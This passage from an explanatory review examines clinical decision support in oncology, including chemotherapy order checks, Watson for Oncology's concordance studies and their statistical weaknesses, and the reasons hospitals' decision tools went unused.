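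Taking one patient through all four decisions counted as a "journey", and there were 120 journeys in each condition. At least one decision departed from the guidelines in 60 journeys without support and 16 with it. An expert panel judged that departures could have harmed the patient in 16 unsupported journeys and one supported journey. One example was failing to take a biopsy when a doctor could feel a lump but the scans looked normal. In ten unsupported journeys and one supported journey, a potentially harmful mistake ended with the patient being discharged, so colleagues would have had little chance to notice it.

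This comparison is stronger than the French before-after studies because each clinician served as their own control and nothing else changed between conditions. The investigators also analysed the results by clinician, which avoids treating five journeys by one doctor as if they came from five doctors. The control condition was probably better than an ordinary clinic, since it displayed the relevant patient data and required clinicians to make every decision, and this could have made the software's benefit look smaller.

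The scoring, however, made the software's success almost certain. The expert panel's answers were the reference standard, and the program's answers already matched them in all 15 cases before the experiment. A clinician who clicked on every green tick would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that clinicians usually follow correct advice, but it did not test how they respond to wrong advice, which OncoDoc2 gave in about a fifth of the decisions in which boards used it. The patient's details were also already on the screen, so clinicians had little opportunity to make the data-entry errors that caused problems in France.

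Patkar and colleagues acknowledge that the patients were simulated and that the cases were more varied than in a typical clinic. They call the findings indicative until a full randomised trial is done. The clinicians became more favourable to computer support after using it. Of the 16 who had been undecided about whether it would improve triple assessment, ten then agreed that it would.

After using simulated patients, the group took its next system, MATE, to a working tumour board at the Royal Free Hospital in London. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues built it because these meetings often have too much on their agenda to work as well as they could (*Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings*, 2012). *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* explains that a system of this type evaluates the patient's data, including other illnesses, during the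 meeting and links each suggestion to its evidence.

Wu and colleagues report that MATE agreed with the board in 93.2 percent of 1,056 patients. MATE was designed to show its suggestions while the board was deliberating, so some of this agreement may reflect its influence on the board. Researchers compared another British program, Lung Cancer Assistant, with the treatments that 4,020 lung cancer patients had received. Its guideline rules matched exactly in 57 percent of cases, and a statistical model in the same program matched in 27 percent. These lower figures do not show that MATE was the better program, because the two studies covered different diseases and used different reference standards.

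MATE's more useful result was that it identified 61 percent more patients as eligible for clinical trials than the board did. Checking a patient against the entry criteria of every open trial is tedious, and doctors in a busy meeting can easily skip it, so software has a clear advantage here. But an eligible patient may decline to join a trial, or her doctor may have a good reason not to ask her. Trial recruitment had risen by 50 percent in the first OncoDoc study, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

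### Checking a chemotherapy order

Doctors use electronic ordering systems after they have chosen a treatment. The doctor selects a named regimen, and the system fills in the drugs, the fluids they are mixed with and the supporting medicines. It then checks the order against the patient's record. Most of these checks belong to the simple level of decision support.

The dose check begins with body surface area. A common formula multiplies height in centimetres by weight in kilograms, divides by 3,600 and takes the square root. The woman in the invented case is 165 cm tall and weighs 72 kg, so her surface area is √(165 × 72 ÷ 3,600), or 1.82 square metres. A drug prescribed at 75 mg per square metre requires a dose of about 136 mg. If the doctor types 1,360 mg, the system can block the order. If the record still has last year's weight of 84 kg, the calculated dose is 147 mg, about 8 percent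 too high. A check with a 10 percent margin would allow that dose even if it used her current weight, and a check that used the old weight would detect no error.

The system checks the interval between treatments by comparing the date of the order with the date of the last treatment. If a patient's regimen repeats every 21 days and someone orders the next cycle on day 14, the system displays a warning, because her bone marrow may not have recovered. It can also track the total dose of drugs such as doxorubicin, a common breast cancer drug that can damage the heart as the total builds up. If a hospital sets a lifetime limit of 450 mg per square metre, a patient who has had seven doses of 60 mg per square metre has reached 420, and an eighth would take her over the limit. A patient with a weak heart might need a much lower limit or a different drug, but the system will apply a lower limit only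 if someone has programmed it or recorded her condition.

An interaction check compares each new drug with the patient's medication list. Capecitabine, a chemotherapy tablet, can dangerously strengthen the effect of the blood thinner warfarin, so ordering them together should trigger an alert. The alert will not appear if the patient's family doctor prescribed the warfarin and the hospital never recorded it. None of these checks can detect that the wrong regimen was chosen if the order for it is written correctly.

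Hospitals usually test electronic chemotherapy ordering systems by counting the errors that pharmacists find before and after the change. Besides the usual weaknesses of a before-after study, this method can show more errors even when safety has improved, because the new system makes errors easier to see or pharmacists start looking harder. Hospitals also tend to computerise their standard regimens first. The unusual and more error-prone orders stay on paper, which makes the electronic system look safer than it is.

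The published results are mostly favourable. Klarenbeek and colleagues cite an earlier oncology review, largely of simple systems, that found fewer prescriber errors and safety events. They also cite a review covering medicine in general, in which decision support significantly improved prescribing or other drug-related measures in 108 of 143 studies, though this vote count does not measure how large the improvements were. Information technology may also introduce hazards of its own. In *Using health information technology in ambulatory cancer care*, Pfeiffer (2020) asked experts to assess this risk in outpatient infusion centres.

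### What an avoided error is worth

Doctors already know what a tenfold overdose of chemotherapy does to the bone marrow, so no survival trial is needed to show that it is dangerous. Preventing such an overdose is worthwhile whether or not average survival at the hospital changes. A trial would also be impractical. If one order in 1,000 led to serious harm through a prescribing error, and a new system halved that rate, investigators would need about 47,000 orders in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more to allow for similarities between patients at the same clinic. A smaller trial could easily find no effect from a system that had prevented several deaths.

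The argument is weaker when the error is minor or when someone else would have caught it. A pharmacist who spots an overdose before mixing the drug has already protected the patient, so catching it earlier mainly saves time. In the British experiment, the expert panel considered most of the departures unlikely to harm anyone. Klarenbeek and colleagues describe a study of pain treatment in cancer patients in which decision support reduced deviations from guidelines by 60 percent but did not significantly change patients' pain scores on the fifth day.

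The argument also applies better to ordering systems than to OncoDoc or MATE. Almost every doctor would call a misplaced decimal point a mistake, but a departure from a guideline may be the right choice for the patient. How much such departures matter in general depends on whether following guidelines lengthens survival.

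## 2012 to 2022: Watson for Oncology and agreement with tumour boards

Watson for Oncology was a commercial product that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold around the world, whereas OncoDoc and MATE were research programs that a handful of hospitals used. Hospitals mostly tested Watson by measuring concordance, which is how often its recommendations matched their own doctors' decisions. The Watson studies are therefore also the largest body of evidence on what concordance can and cannot measure.

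### How Watson ranked treatments

Watson for Oncology analysed facts about the patient, such as the stage of the cancer, other illnesses and earlier treatments. The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, reports that it used more than 100 of these at Manipal Hospitals in India, where doctors opened it with an "Ask Watson" button in the electronic record. It then sorted treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (amber) and "not recommended" (red). For the invented 66-year-old with early breast cancer and a weak heart, it might have listed one chemotherapy regimen in green, a gentler one in amber and a drug that damages the heart in red. Links beside the options led to supporting research.

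Watson's treatment rankings came from people who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics, KQED reported in 2017. They did not come from the medical text it had processed, although publicity emphasised how much text it could handle. That text amounted to nearly 15 million pages by December 2015, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine*. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) describes the process for breast cancer. Watson produced options for more than 550 test cases, specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering scored them, and the developers fed the scores back into the system. Green marked the approach those specialists preferred, and amber marked alternatives supported by evidence.

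The specialists also used the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. A study that compared Watson with a tumour board in Bangalore or Seoul therefore largely compared that board with doctors in New York.

### Sales, criticism and withdrawal

IBM began selling the system in about 2014. IBM executive John Kelly said in 2017 that the company had "bet the ranch" on health care. According to Low (2018), the company had spent almost $5 billion on health acquisitions since 2015.

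In a separate project that began in 2012, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston tried to build its own Watson-based adviser, starting with leukaemia. University of Texas auditors found in 2016 that the centre had spent about $62 million on it. The adviser never entered routine clinical use. The auditors examined contracts and payments, not the quality of the advice, so their findings are better evidence of how the centre managed the project than of how well the software worked.

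In *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, IBM counted more than 30 hospitals and health systems as users of Watson for Oncology in December 2016. In September 2017, an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, also published in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that the product was falling far short of IBM's promises. Doctors outside the United States complained, according to Cancer Health, that the advice favoured American patients and methods, and IBM had published no scientific paper on how the system affected doctors or patients.

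A second STAT report, in July 2018, described internal IBM documents from presentations that Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy health chief, had given in mid-2017. Best Practice AI's *IBM Health's Watson for Oncology is criticised* quotes press coverage of the documents' main finding, that medical experts working with the software had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". These examples don't provide an error rate, and a bad recommendation does not harm a patient if the doctor rejects it. But they point to a weakness in concordance, which counts a dangerous recommendation and a harmless difference of preference as one disagreement each. A system could therefore match a board in nine cases out of ten and still be unsafe.

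IBM said around that time that 230 hospitals used Watson for Oncology and that it had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, or about 365 per hospital. IBM eventually withdrew the product, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

### A second look at the disagreements

The best-known test took place at the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Centre in Bangalore. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) compared Watson's advice with the tumour board's decisions on 638 breast cancers from 2014 to 2016. Four of the eleven authors, including Norden, worked or had worked for IBM. Another author, Edward Shortliffe, had led the ONCOCIN project.

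The researchers ran all the cases through Watson in 2016 and counted a match if the board's treatment appeared in the green or amber group. Watson matched 73 percent of the original decisions. The board then reviewed the cases where they disagreed, without seeing Watson's advice. Agreement rose to 90 percent according to the results presented in December 2016, or 93 percent according to the published paper.

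A second review was justified because some of the original decisions were two years old and predated drugs and guidelines available in 2016. IBM took the rise in agreement as evidence that Watson had kept up with the science.

The board reviewed only the disagreements, so the reference standard was its 2016 opinion for 172 patients and the original decision for the other 466 or so. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, pointed out that agreement could then only rise or stay the same. If the board had also moved away from Watson's advice on some of the 466, the study could not have detected it.

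Agreement can rise under this procedure even if medicine has not changed. Suppose that 100 patients each have two equally good options, the board picks between them at random, and Watson always recommends the first. They agree on about 50 patients. If the board reconsiders the other 50, it will pick the first option for about 25 of them, and agreement will rise to about 75 percent. If it had reconsidered all 100, agreement would have stayed at about 50 percent. Blinding does not remove this effect, because it comes from reconsidering only the cases where the board and Watson disagreed.

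Nobody knows how much of the rise in agreement at Manipal came from reviewing only the cases where the board and Watson first disagreed. If the board had also reviewed the cases where they first agreed, and had decided against Watson's advice in 10 percent of them, final agreement would have been about 86 percent instead of 93. Coiera considered only the initial figure of 73 percent usable.

Agreement also varied widely around that average. In the conference results, Watson matched the original decisions in 79 percent of 514 non-metastatic cases but only 46 percent of 124 metastatic ones, where the cancer had spread to distant organs. Agreement was 68 percent for triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs depend on, and 35 percent for metastatic cancers without the HER2 receptor. Somashekhar attributed this difference to doctors having fewer treatments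 to choose from in triple-negative disease. After the second review, receptor status alone no longer made a difference, but agreement was still lower in stages I and IV than in stages II and III.

The doctors made their decisions before anyone consulted Watson, so they cannot have overridden its advice. IBM nevertheless suggested that in metastatic cases they had often overridden sound advice because of a patient's circumstances. The doctors may well have had good reasons for their decisions, but no independent experts judged for the study whether they or Watson were right.

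Coiera also questioned how much of the work Watson had done. Two oncology fellows read each patient's record and entered the data by hand, and the paper did not report how often they would have entered the same case the same way. The manual entry also casts doubt on a speed comparison given at the conference, where the presenters reported a median of 40 seconds for Watson and an average of 20 minutes for doctors. Reading the record is a large part of the job, and the 40 seconds can hardly have included it. The study also excluded several rare types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on, so its results apply only to the other types.

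### Averages across hospitals

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) identified nine studies with 2,463 patients and reported overall agreement of 81.5 percent between Watson and tumour boards. That figure comes from eight of the studies, in which Watson matched the board in 1,473 of 1,807 cases. It excludes the ninth, a South Korean study of 656 colon cancers, which gave no separate figure for treatments Watson rated "for consideration". When Zhou and colleagues counted only "recommended" treatments, they could use all nine studies, and agreement fell to 52.7 percent.

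Manipal supplied 1,000 of the 1,807 cases, made up of 638 breast cancers and 362 lung, colon and rectal cancers from a conference abstract. The breast cancer totals in the meta-analysis are possible only if it used the agreement figure from after the second review. Using the original 73 percent would make the pooled result about 74 percent. Wu and colleagues list 65.8 percent agreement for the omitted Korean study, and also including that study would lower the pooled result to about 72 percent.

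A later and larger meta-analysis found similar agreement. Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023), in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, pooled 18 studies and found agreement of 72.7 percent for stages I and II and 73.4 percent for stages III and IV. Most of the studies they reviewed concerned Watson. These averages combine opposite patterns. In breast cancer, agreement was higher in the later stages (84.1 percent against 72.8), and in gastric cancer it was lower (45 against 55). Combining stages III and IV also hides any contrast between them, such as the one at Manipal. Oehring and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies. Their measure of inconsistency, I², was 88 percent, which means that chance explains little of the variation between results, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

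Wu and colleagues report that Watson's agreement with tumour boards ranged from 23.2 to 95.8 percent across 26 studies, and they did not calculate an average. But their table includes a lower figure, 11.9 percent for 42 gastric cancers at a Chinese hospital. The highest figure represents 23 of 24 women with ovarian cancer, and with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80 percent.

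The 23.2 percent agreement came from *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2018), a South Korean study of 95 breast cancers. A gene expression assay estimates from the activity of a tumour's genes whether chemotherapy is likely to help. Without the assay result, Watson correctly identified 21 percent of the patients who did not need chemotherapy, compared with 80 percent when the result was included. The low agreement was therefore mainly due to the missing result.

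### Why agreement varied so much

Some disagreements arose because doctors could not prescribe what Watson recommended. In a Chinese study by Zhao and colleagues, reported by Wu and colleagues, Watson matched the board for 27.5 percent of 102 women with metastatic breast cancer. About 30 of the 74 disagreements occurred because CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that slow the division of cancer cells, were not yet available in China. If they had been, and the board had prescribed them each time, agreement would have been about 57 percent with no change to the software. In most of the other disagreements, Watson recommended a single chemotherapy drug and the board preferred a combination.

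In South Korea, by contrast, agreement fell when access to drugs improved. Lee and colleagues found that agreement on metastatic colorectal cancer was 64.2 percent before the health system began paying for biologic drugs, which act on specific molecules, and 20.3 percent afterwards. Doctors had adopted the new drugs, while Watson still favoured the older chemotherapy. Agreement was therefore low in Korea because Watson's advice was out of date, whereas in China the cause was mostly not a fault in the advice. A hospital could not have distinguished these situations from the percentages alone.

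Agreement also depended on local guidelines, even where drugs were plentiful. In 2017, oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, Denmark's leading hospital, tried Watson on 31 virtual patients. About a third of its recommendations matched the hospital's practice, a third were similar and a third were completely different. One of the doctors called the last group seriously flawed. Two explanations came out of discussions with IBM's team. Watson followed American guidelines, and its trainers gave more weight to American trials, some of which the Danish doctors considered biased. With only 31 patients, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 50 percent, so the pilot's explanations are more useful than its percentages. Someone has to decide which trials to trust most, and Watson's users could not see how its trainers had decided.

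Martin, Ruta and colleagues (2023), in *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system*, estimated how much such differences contribute to disagreement at Guy's Cancer Centre in London. They compared Watson's advice on 213 cases of early breast cancer with the consensus of two oncologists and two surgeons. Watson's advice matched the specific treatment in 70 percent of cases. The researchers identified four differences between American and British practice, the most common being that Guy's gave carboplatin before surgery for triple-negative cancers. When they counted these differences as agreement, the rate rose to 89 percent. The higher figure assumes that IBM could have adapted the software to British practice without introducing new errors. Nobody tried to adapt it, and the researchers doubted that retraining it for every region would make commercial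 sense.

They also scored human specialists in the same way, which most concordance studies don't do. The four doctors split into two pairs, and each pair judged the cases separately. One pair matched the consensus on 93 percent of treatments and the other on 82 percent, even though the consensus was the four doctors' own. Where specialists differ this much, a system that scores 89 percent may be as close to the consensus as anyone can expect.

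Agreement was lower for older patients in many of the studies. At Manipal, the odds of agreement for women aged 75 or over were less than a hundredth of those for women under 45. Older patients are more likely to have other illnesses and to prefer milder treatment, and a doctor can weigh these factors more easily than a program can. Doctors at McNamara and colleagues' cancer centre in New Jersey noticed that Watson's options for older women were more aggressive than the doctors' own choices.

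Cancer stage had no consistent effect on agreement. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, agreement on lung cancer was 91 percent in stage IV and 63 percent in earlier stages, though this difference could have been due to chance. Most other cancers showed the reverse pattern. Several studies found higher agreement when a lung tumour had a known gene mutation, which often indicates one drug, but doctors treating metastatic breast cancer often have several reasonable choices. Agreement partly depends on how many acceptable options a patient has, so a high figure may only mean that the cases were easy.

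### What counts as a match

Most studies of Watson counted the doctors' treatment as a match if it was in either the "recommended" or the "for consideration" group. Coiera reports the split between these two groups for the original decisions at Manipal, and Wu and colleagues report the rest.

| Cases | "Recommended" only | With "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|
| Manipal, 638 breast cancers, original decisions | 46% | 73% |
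| Manipal, same cases after the second review | 62% | 93% |
| China, 1,301 breast cancers | 25% | 69% |
| China, 310 lung cancers | 35% | 85% |
| South Korea, 207 thyroid cancers | 77% | 77% |

Counting both groups can be justified because many patients have more than one good option, and IBM intended the amber treatments as acceptable alternatives. Calling it an error when Watson lists a board's choice second is too harsh. But a longer list is more likely to include the board's choice, whatever the list's quality, and Coiera noted that the Manipal paper did not report how many options Watson listed. A list of ten treatments would match nearly every board's choice without helping the board decide. Coiera suggested reporting how far down the list the board's choice appeared, as researchers do when they evaluate search engines.

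Even a match on a single treatment can be due to chance. If most patients with a certain cancer receive the same standard treatment, two doctors who never look at the patient's record will often agree. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose that patients can receive a standard treatment or one alternative, and that a tumour board and a system each choose the standard treatment 80 percent of the time. If their choices are unrelated, both will choose the standard treatment in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of cases and the alternative in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 68 percent. If they actually agree in 75 percent of cases, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22, which is low. For 200 patients, the decisions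 look like this:

| | Board chooses standard | Board chooses alternative |
|---|---|---|
| System chooses standard | 135 | 25 |
| System chooses alternative | 25 | 15 |

The board departs from the standard treatment for 40 patients, and the system also departs from it for only 15 of them. These are the patients for whom a board most needs advice. A program that recommended the standard treatment for every patient would agree with the board 80 percent of the time, more than the system's 75 percent, but its kappa would be 0.

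Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. If the board and the system each choose the standard treatment for 95 percent of patients and agree on 92 percent, kappa is only 0.16. It also requires one choice per patient from a fixed set of treatments, while Watson offered a ranked list. A table like the one above is more informative than kappa or percent agreement because it shows which kinds of decision the system gets wrong. The results that Wu and colleagues list for Watson are nearly all plain percentages, so readers cannot work out how much of the agreement was due to chance.

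### Blinded judges in Bangkok

Suwanvecho and colleagues measured more than agreement at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They compared Watson's recommendation with the treatment the patient's doctor had chosen, and when the two differed, a panel of experienced oncologists judged both without knowing which was which. ONCOCIN's developers had tested their program in much the same way three decades earlier, and Shortliffe took part in both studies.

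Of 313 pairs of treatments, 166 were identical and did not go to the panel. In the other 147, the panel found the doctors' treatment acceptable in 100 and Watson's in 72. It accepted neither treatment in 28 pairs, only the doctors' in 47, and only Watson's in 19. An ordinary concordance study would have counted those 19 against Watson, even though the panel found the doctors' treatment unacceptable.

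The doctors therefore did better overall, but they had an advantage because the panel came from their own hospital and defined "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's practice. A New York panel might have reached a different result. The researchers also helped Watson by including only cases in which its recommended treatments were available in Thailand. When the panel found both treatments acceptable but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times, which is no real difference.

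### Did Watson change doctors' decisions?

Some researchers tested whether seeing Watson's advice changed doctors' decisions. In China, Xu and colleagues asked ten oncologists to recommend treatments for 1,977 patients with complex breast cancer, then showed them Watson's options. The Hospitalist reports that the initial recommendations agreed with Watson's 56 percent of the time. After seeing the options, the oncologists changed their decision for 105 patients, or 5 percent. If all the changes came from the roughly 870 cases of disagreement, the oncologists changed their decision in about one in eight of those cases.

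Adherence to the NCCN guidelines rose by only half a percentage point. Flaws in Watson's advice may explain this as much as doctors' stubbornness does. The oncologists attributed a third of their disagreements with Watson to its advice being inconsistent with the guidelines, which were one of its main sources.

Out of 213 cases at Guy's, one pair of specialists changed one decision after seeing Watson's advice and the other pair changed three. In *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Manipal board revised 136 of 1,000 decisions after seeing Watson's recommendations. The board said that Watson had supplied evidence for newer treatments in 55 percent of the revised cases and a better personalised alternative in 30 percent. The researchers called the 13.6 percent an "incremental advantage", but this assumes that every change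 was for the better. A separate panel could have tested that assumption by judging the original and revised decisions blind, as in Bangkok.

Watson had a much larger effect on doctors working outside their specialty. McNamara and colleagues gave cases from a set of 88 breast cancers to three breast specialists and ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers ("novices"). The novices chose a "recommended" or "for consideration" treatment 75.5 percent of the time without Watson and 95.3 percent of the time with it. The specialists' rate hardly changed, from 89.7 to 88.5 percent.

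McNamara and colleagues concluded that Watson improved the novices' decisions. This is plausible, since the specialists mostly agreed with Watson and the novices moved in the same direction. But the study counted a decision as good if it agreed with Watson, so a novice who accepted every suggestion would have scored 100 percent. The novices also ended up agreeing with Watson more than the specialists did, which suggests that they sometimes followed advice a specialist would have rejected. For a 77-year-old woman with a small hormone-sensitive tumour, Watson recommended chemotherapy, while two specialists chose hormone treatment. A novice's switch to chemotherapy for her would have counted as an improvement. Novices stand to gain the most from such a system but are also the least able to notice its mistakes, and the study cannot distinguish learning from automation bias.

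Wu and colleagues report three other studies, two of colorectal cancer and one of gastric cancer, in which patients lived longer when their treatment had matched Watson's recommendation. In the gastric study, average survival was 30.0 months with a match and 16.4 months without one. These comparisons do not show that following Watson helped, because doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is too frail for it, and frail patients die sooner whatever they receive. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about stage, since patients with advanced colorectal cancer received matching treatment less often and also died sooner. The gastric researchers adjusted for other factors and still found a death rate 69 percent lower in the matched group. That is an implausibly large benefit from choosing between treatments that doctors already use, which suggests that the adjustment missed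 important differences between the patients.

### Agreement as a first test

Researchers who defend concordance see it as an early step in validation. Measuring it can cheaply expose serious faults before any doctor relies on the system, and it makes later trials easier to interpret. If a trial of an untested system finds no benefit, the advice may have been poor or the doctors may have ignored good advice. Measuring accuracy beforehand helps rule out the first explanation. Coiera accepted this much, describing measures like concordance as a technical checkpoint on the way to a major clinical trial.

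The defence is sound but limited, and it applies equally to the language models that researchers have since compared with tumour boards. It is strongest when a study also scores human specialists, reports each group of recommendations separately and records the reasons for disagreement. At Guy's, the list of four differences in practice was more useful than the 70 percent figure for identifying what the hospital would have to fix.

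A test of agreement with tumour boards is an early test and should come before a product is on sale, but more than 30 hospitals and health systems were already using Watson when the first Manipal results appeared. IBM used such results to promote Watson. In a later article on studies from Manipal and elsewhere, IBM wrote that Watson "agrees" with expert physicians in the vast majority of cases.

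## 2014 to 2025: why tools that tested well went unused

By IBM's count, Watson for Oncology reached more than 200 hospitals before the company withdrew it. That number does not measure how often doctors opened the software or changed a treatment because of it. "Adoption" can mean that a hospital buys a tool, that clinicians or patients have access to it, that they use it, or that its advice changes a decision, and a tool can succeed at one of these and fail at the next.

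### From purchase to a changed decision

In the Netherlands, 33 hospitals agreed to give men with localised prostate cancer a decision aid, a booklet or website that explains the treatment options. Cuypers, Al-Itejawi and colleagues (2019) found in *Introducing Decision Aids into Routine Prostate Cancer Care in The Netherlands* that only 908 of an estimated 2,285 eligible men, or 40 percent, received one. The share ranged from 2 percent at one hospital to more than 80 percent at others. Most of the men who received an aid and answered a questionnaire were satisfied with it. Counting participating hospitals or surveying only users would therefore have made the programme look successful.

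Heavy use does not guarantee an effect either. More than 26,000 patients have used a German website of the same kind since 2016, according to *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* (2026), but a large randomised trial found no effect on the outcomes it measured after four weeks. The evaluators then questioned users immediately before and after a session. Among the 880 with complete data, the average score for uncertainty and conflict about the decision fell from 37.5 to 20.1. The two results could both be correct if the benefit fades, or if men without the website catch up within a month. But the second study had no comparison group, and 61 percent of its participants did not provide complete data.

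The measured rate of use depends on what researchers count. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 controlled studies from all areas of medicine and found that clinicians used the systems in 34.2 percent of possible cases. The figure was 65.6 percent in studies that counted clinicians who had ever used the system, 32.9 percent in those that counted patients, and 26.1 percent in those that counted single events, such as alerts. A doctor who tried a system once in ten months would count as a user by the first measure but show almost no use by the other two. Results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to use at any one hospital.

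Reviewers sometimes confuse these meanings. Böhm-Hustede, Lubasch and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation and adoption*, cite the 34.2 percent as the share of systems adopted in practice. But Kouri and colleagues would have found the same figure if every hospital had kept its system and clinicians had opened it for about a third of their patients.

### Eight tools for the consulting room

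Yung, Kay and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Based Decision Tools for Shared Therapeutic Decision-making in Oncology*, looked for tools that cancer doctors use with patients to choose a treatment. They kept ten studies, covering eight tools, out of 4,431 articles. They rated six studies positive, three neutral and one negative, and concluded that adoption remained low.

The reviewers noted that some academic and community practices used the technology routinely, but they did not count how many of the eight tools reached routine use. Their conclusion that adoption was low is plausible, but ten mostly short studies are weak evidence for it. Only six of the ten considered the doctors' point of view, and all ten had some risk of bias.

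The best-tested tool was Adjuvant!, the prognostic calculator also known as Adjuvant Online. In a US randomised trial, 58 percent of women with less severe breast tumours chose adjuvant therapy after a consultation that used it, compared with 87 percent of those who received a pamphlet. These women had the least to gain from the therapy, so the tool probably spared some of them a treatment with side effects and little benefit. COMBAT was a Norwegian program that advised on pain treatment for cancer patients. Researchers compared 80 patients before its introduction with 134 afterwards and found no change in doctors' behaviour and no improvement in pain.

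Yung and colleagues list several reasons why doctors might not use such tools. Some tools were not linked to the electronic record or available on the doctor's desktop, and some lacked information that doctors wanted. Some doctors thought the tools made patients more anxious. Adjuvant! added an average of five minutes to a consultation, which Yung and colleagues consider acceptable in an hour-long visit but possibly objectionable in a ten-minute one. The ten studies provided no direct evidence about funding, regulation or hospital policy, so the list may overstate the importance of faults in the software.

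### Who controls the advice

Liberati, Ruggiero and colleagues (2017), in *What hinders the uptake of computerized decision support systems in hospitals?*, examined the organisational side. They interviewed 13 doctors, eight nurses, five managers and four IT specialists at four Italian hospitals. A cancer hospital and a general hospital already had decision support linked to their electronic records, while two orthopaedic hospitals had none. The researchers grouped the answers into six "positions", ordered by how much control clinicians felt they had over the system:

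1. Doctors regard medicine as a craft learned from experts and see little use for research evidence or computers.
2. They see the system as a threat to their judgement and fear that a court could use its advice against them.
3. They are willing to consider the advice but want to know who selected the evidence.
4. They call the system useful for someone else. Surgeons suggest physicians, and senior doctors suggest junior ones.
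5. They accept it as a second check and complain mainly about irrelevant alerts and poor links to the record.
6. They adapt the system to their work and change their practice in response to what they learn from it.

Nobody said they held the first position themselves, though some attributed it to colleagues, and nobody thought their hospital had reached the sixth. The positions resemble stages of acceptance, but Liberati and colleagues stress that hospitals do not necessarily pass through them in order. People at the same hospital often held different positions, and strong objections persisted even where the technology was advanced.

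The order is still useful in practice. A better screen layout may help a doctor in the fifth position, but it will not reassure one who fears being sued. However, thirty interviews cannot show how common each attitude is, and the orthopaedic doctors had not yet used the system they described.

Obstacles also change after a system is installed. In *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) sorted 67 papers by how long ago the system had been introduced. Individual factors, such as the user's confidence and experience, appeared more often after the first six months, and reports of clinicians working around a system's limitations came from systems at least five years old. Most of the papers studied a system at only one point in time, so some of these findings may reflect differences between systems rather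 than changes over time.

### How a tool loses its users

Böhm-Hustede and colleagues combined 30 reviews covering 721 studies and listed 101 factors that affect adoption. The reviews most often mentioned usability, perceived usefulness, organisational readiness, training, trust and fit with the workflow. Böhm-Hustede and colleagues note that a factor can be mentioned often without having a large effect. Individual cases from oncology are more useful for understanding how adoption problems begin.

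Tools often went unused because doctors had to enter the same data twice, for example by recording a tumour's stage in the patient's record and then typing it into a separate program. SEER*CSC, a US calculator of cancer survival, had no link to the record, and its users found data entry too slow. A program may also not work if nobody has recorded the information it needs. Wu and colleagues report that researchers testing the Dutch program Oncoguide across several hospitals had to exclude 16.6 percent of cases because of missing information. Kouri and colleagues found higher use where developers had checked beforehand that the necessary patient data were available and reliable. This was an exploratory analysis, but checking takes little effort compared with installing a system that lacks the data it needs.

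Advice can also come too late. A patient may leave the first consultation expecting surgery, and a decision aid that arrives two weeks later then has to overcome that expectation. In the Dutch project, about a quarter of the men who answered the questionnaire did not report receiving the aid within a week of diagnosis, and satisfaction was highest among those who did. An experienced doctor may decide before opening the software. At City of Hope, a US cancer centre, many doctors who treat only one or two types of cancer already know the current options and do not rely on the centre's treatment software to choose among them.

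Even a popular tool can become outdated as treatments change. *Internet tools to enhance breast cancer care* (2016) calls Adjuvant! probably the most widely used tool for estimating the benefits of hormone treatment and chemotherapy after surgery. But *Are online prediction tools a valid alternative to genomic profiling* (2017) explains that its data did not cover the benefit of trastuzumab, a drug for HER2-positive breast cancer, which made it less useful for those patients. If doctors know that a calculator omits a major drug, they have to correct its estimate by hand or do without it.

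Other recommendations are current but impractical. In a Chinese study of Watson by Wu and colleagues, nine of the 46 disagreements over adjuvant treatment for breast cancer arose because patients refused a recommended treatment that their insurance did not cover. Doctors who repeatedly receive such advice stop reading it. A physician at the Italian general hospital said that if most alerts are useless, "you start ignoring them". Kouri and colleagues found higher use of decision support in projects that also addressed other obstacles to the recommended care, such as the cost of a drug.

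Threats to autonomy can deter doctors even when the advice is good. At the Italian cancer hospital, doctors asked an IT specialist what would happen if they didn't follow the system's recommendation. The specialist thought the legal position needed clarifying. Until it is clear, a doctor may feel safer not using the program than using it and recording a disagreement. One surgeon elsewhere worried that nurses would use the system to check doctors' decisions, but a nurse at the general hospital valued it for that reason.

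Finally, nobody may be responsible for maintaining a tool. City of Hope standardised its treatments for chemotherapy-related nausea into 52 sets of orders in 2017. By 2022 it had more than 157, because individual doctors had asked various programmers for their own versions and no central group oversaw the requests.

### What upkeep takes at City of Hope

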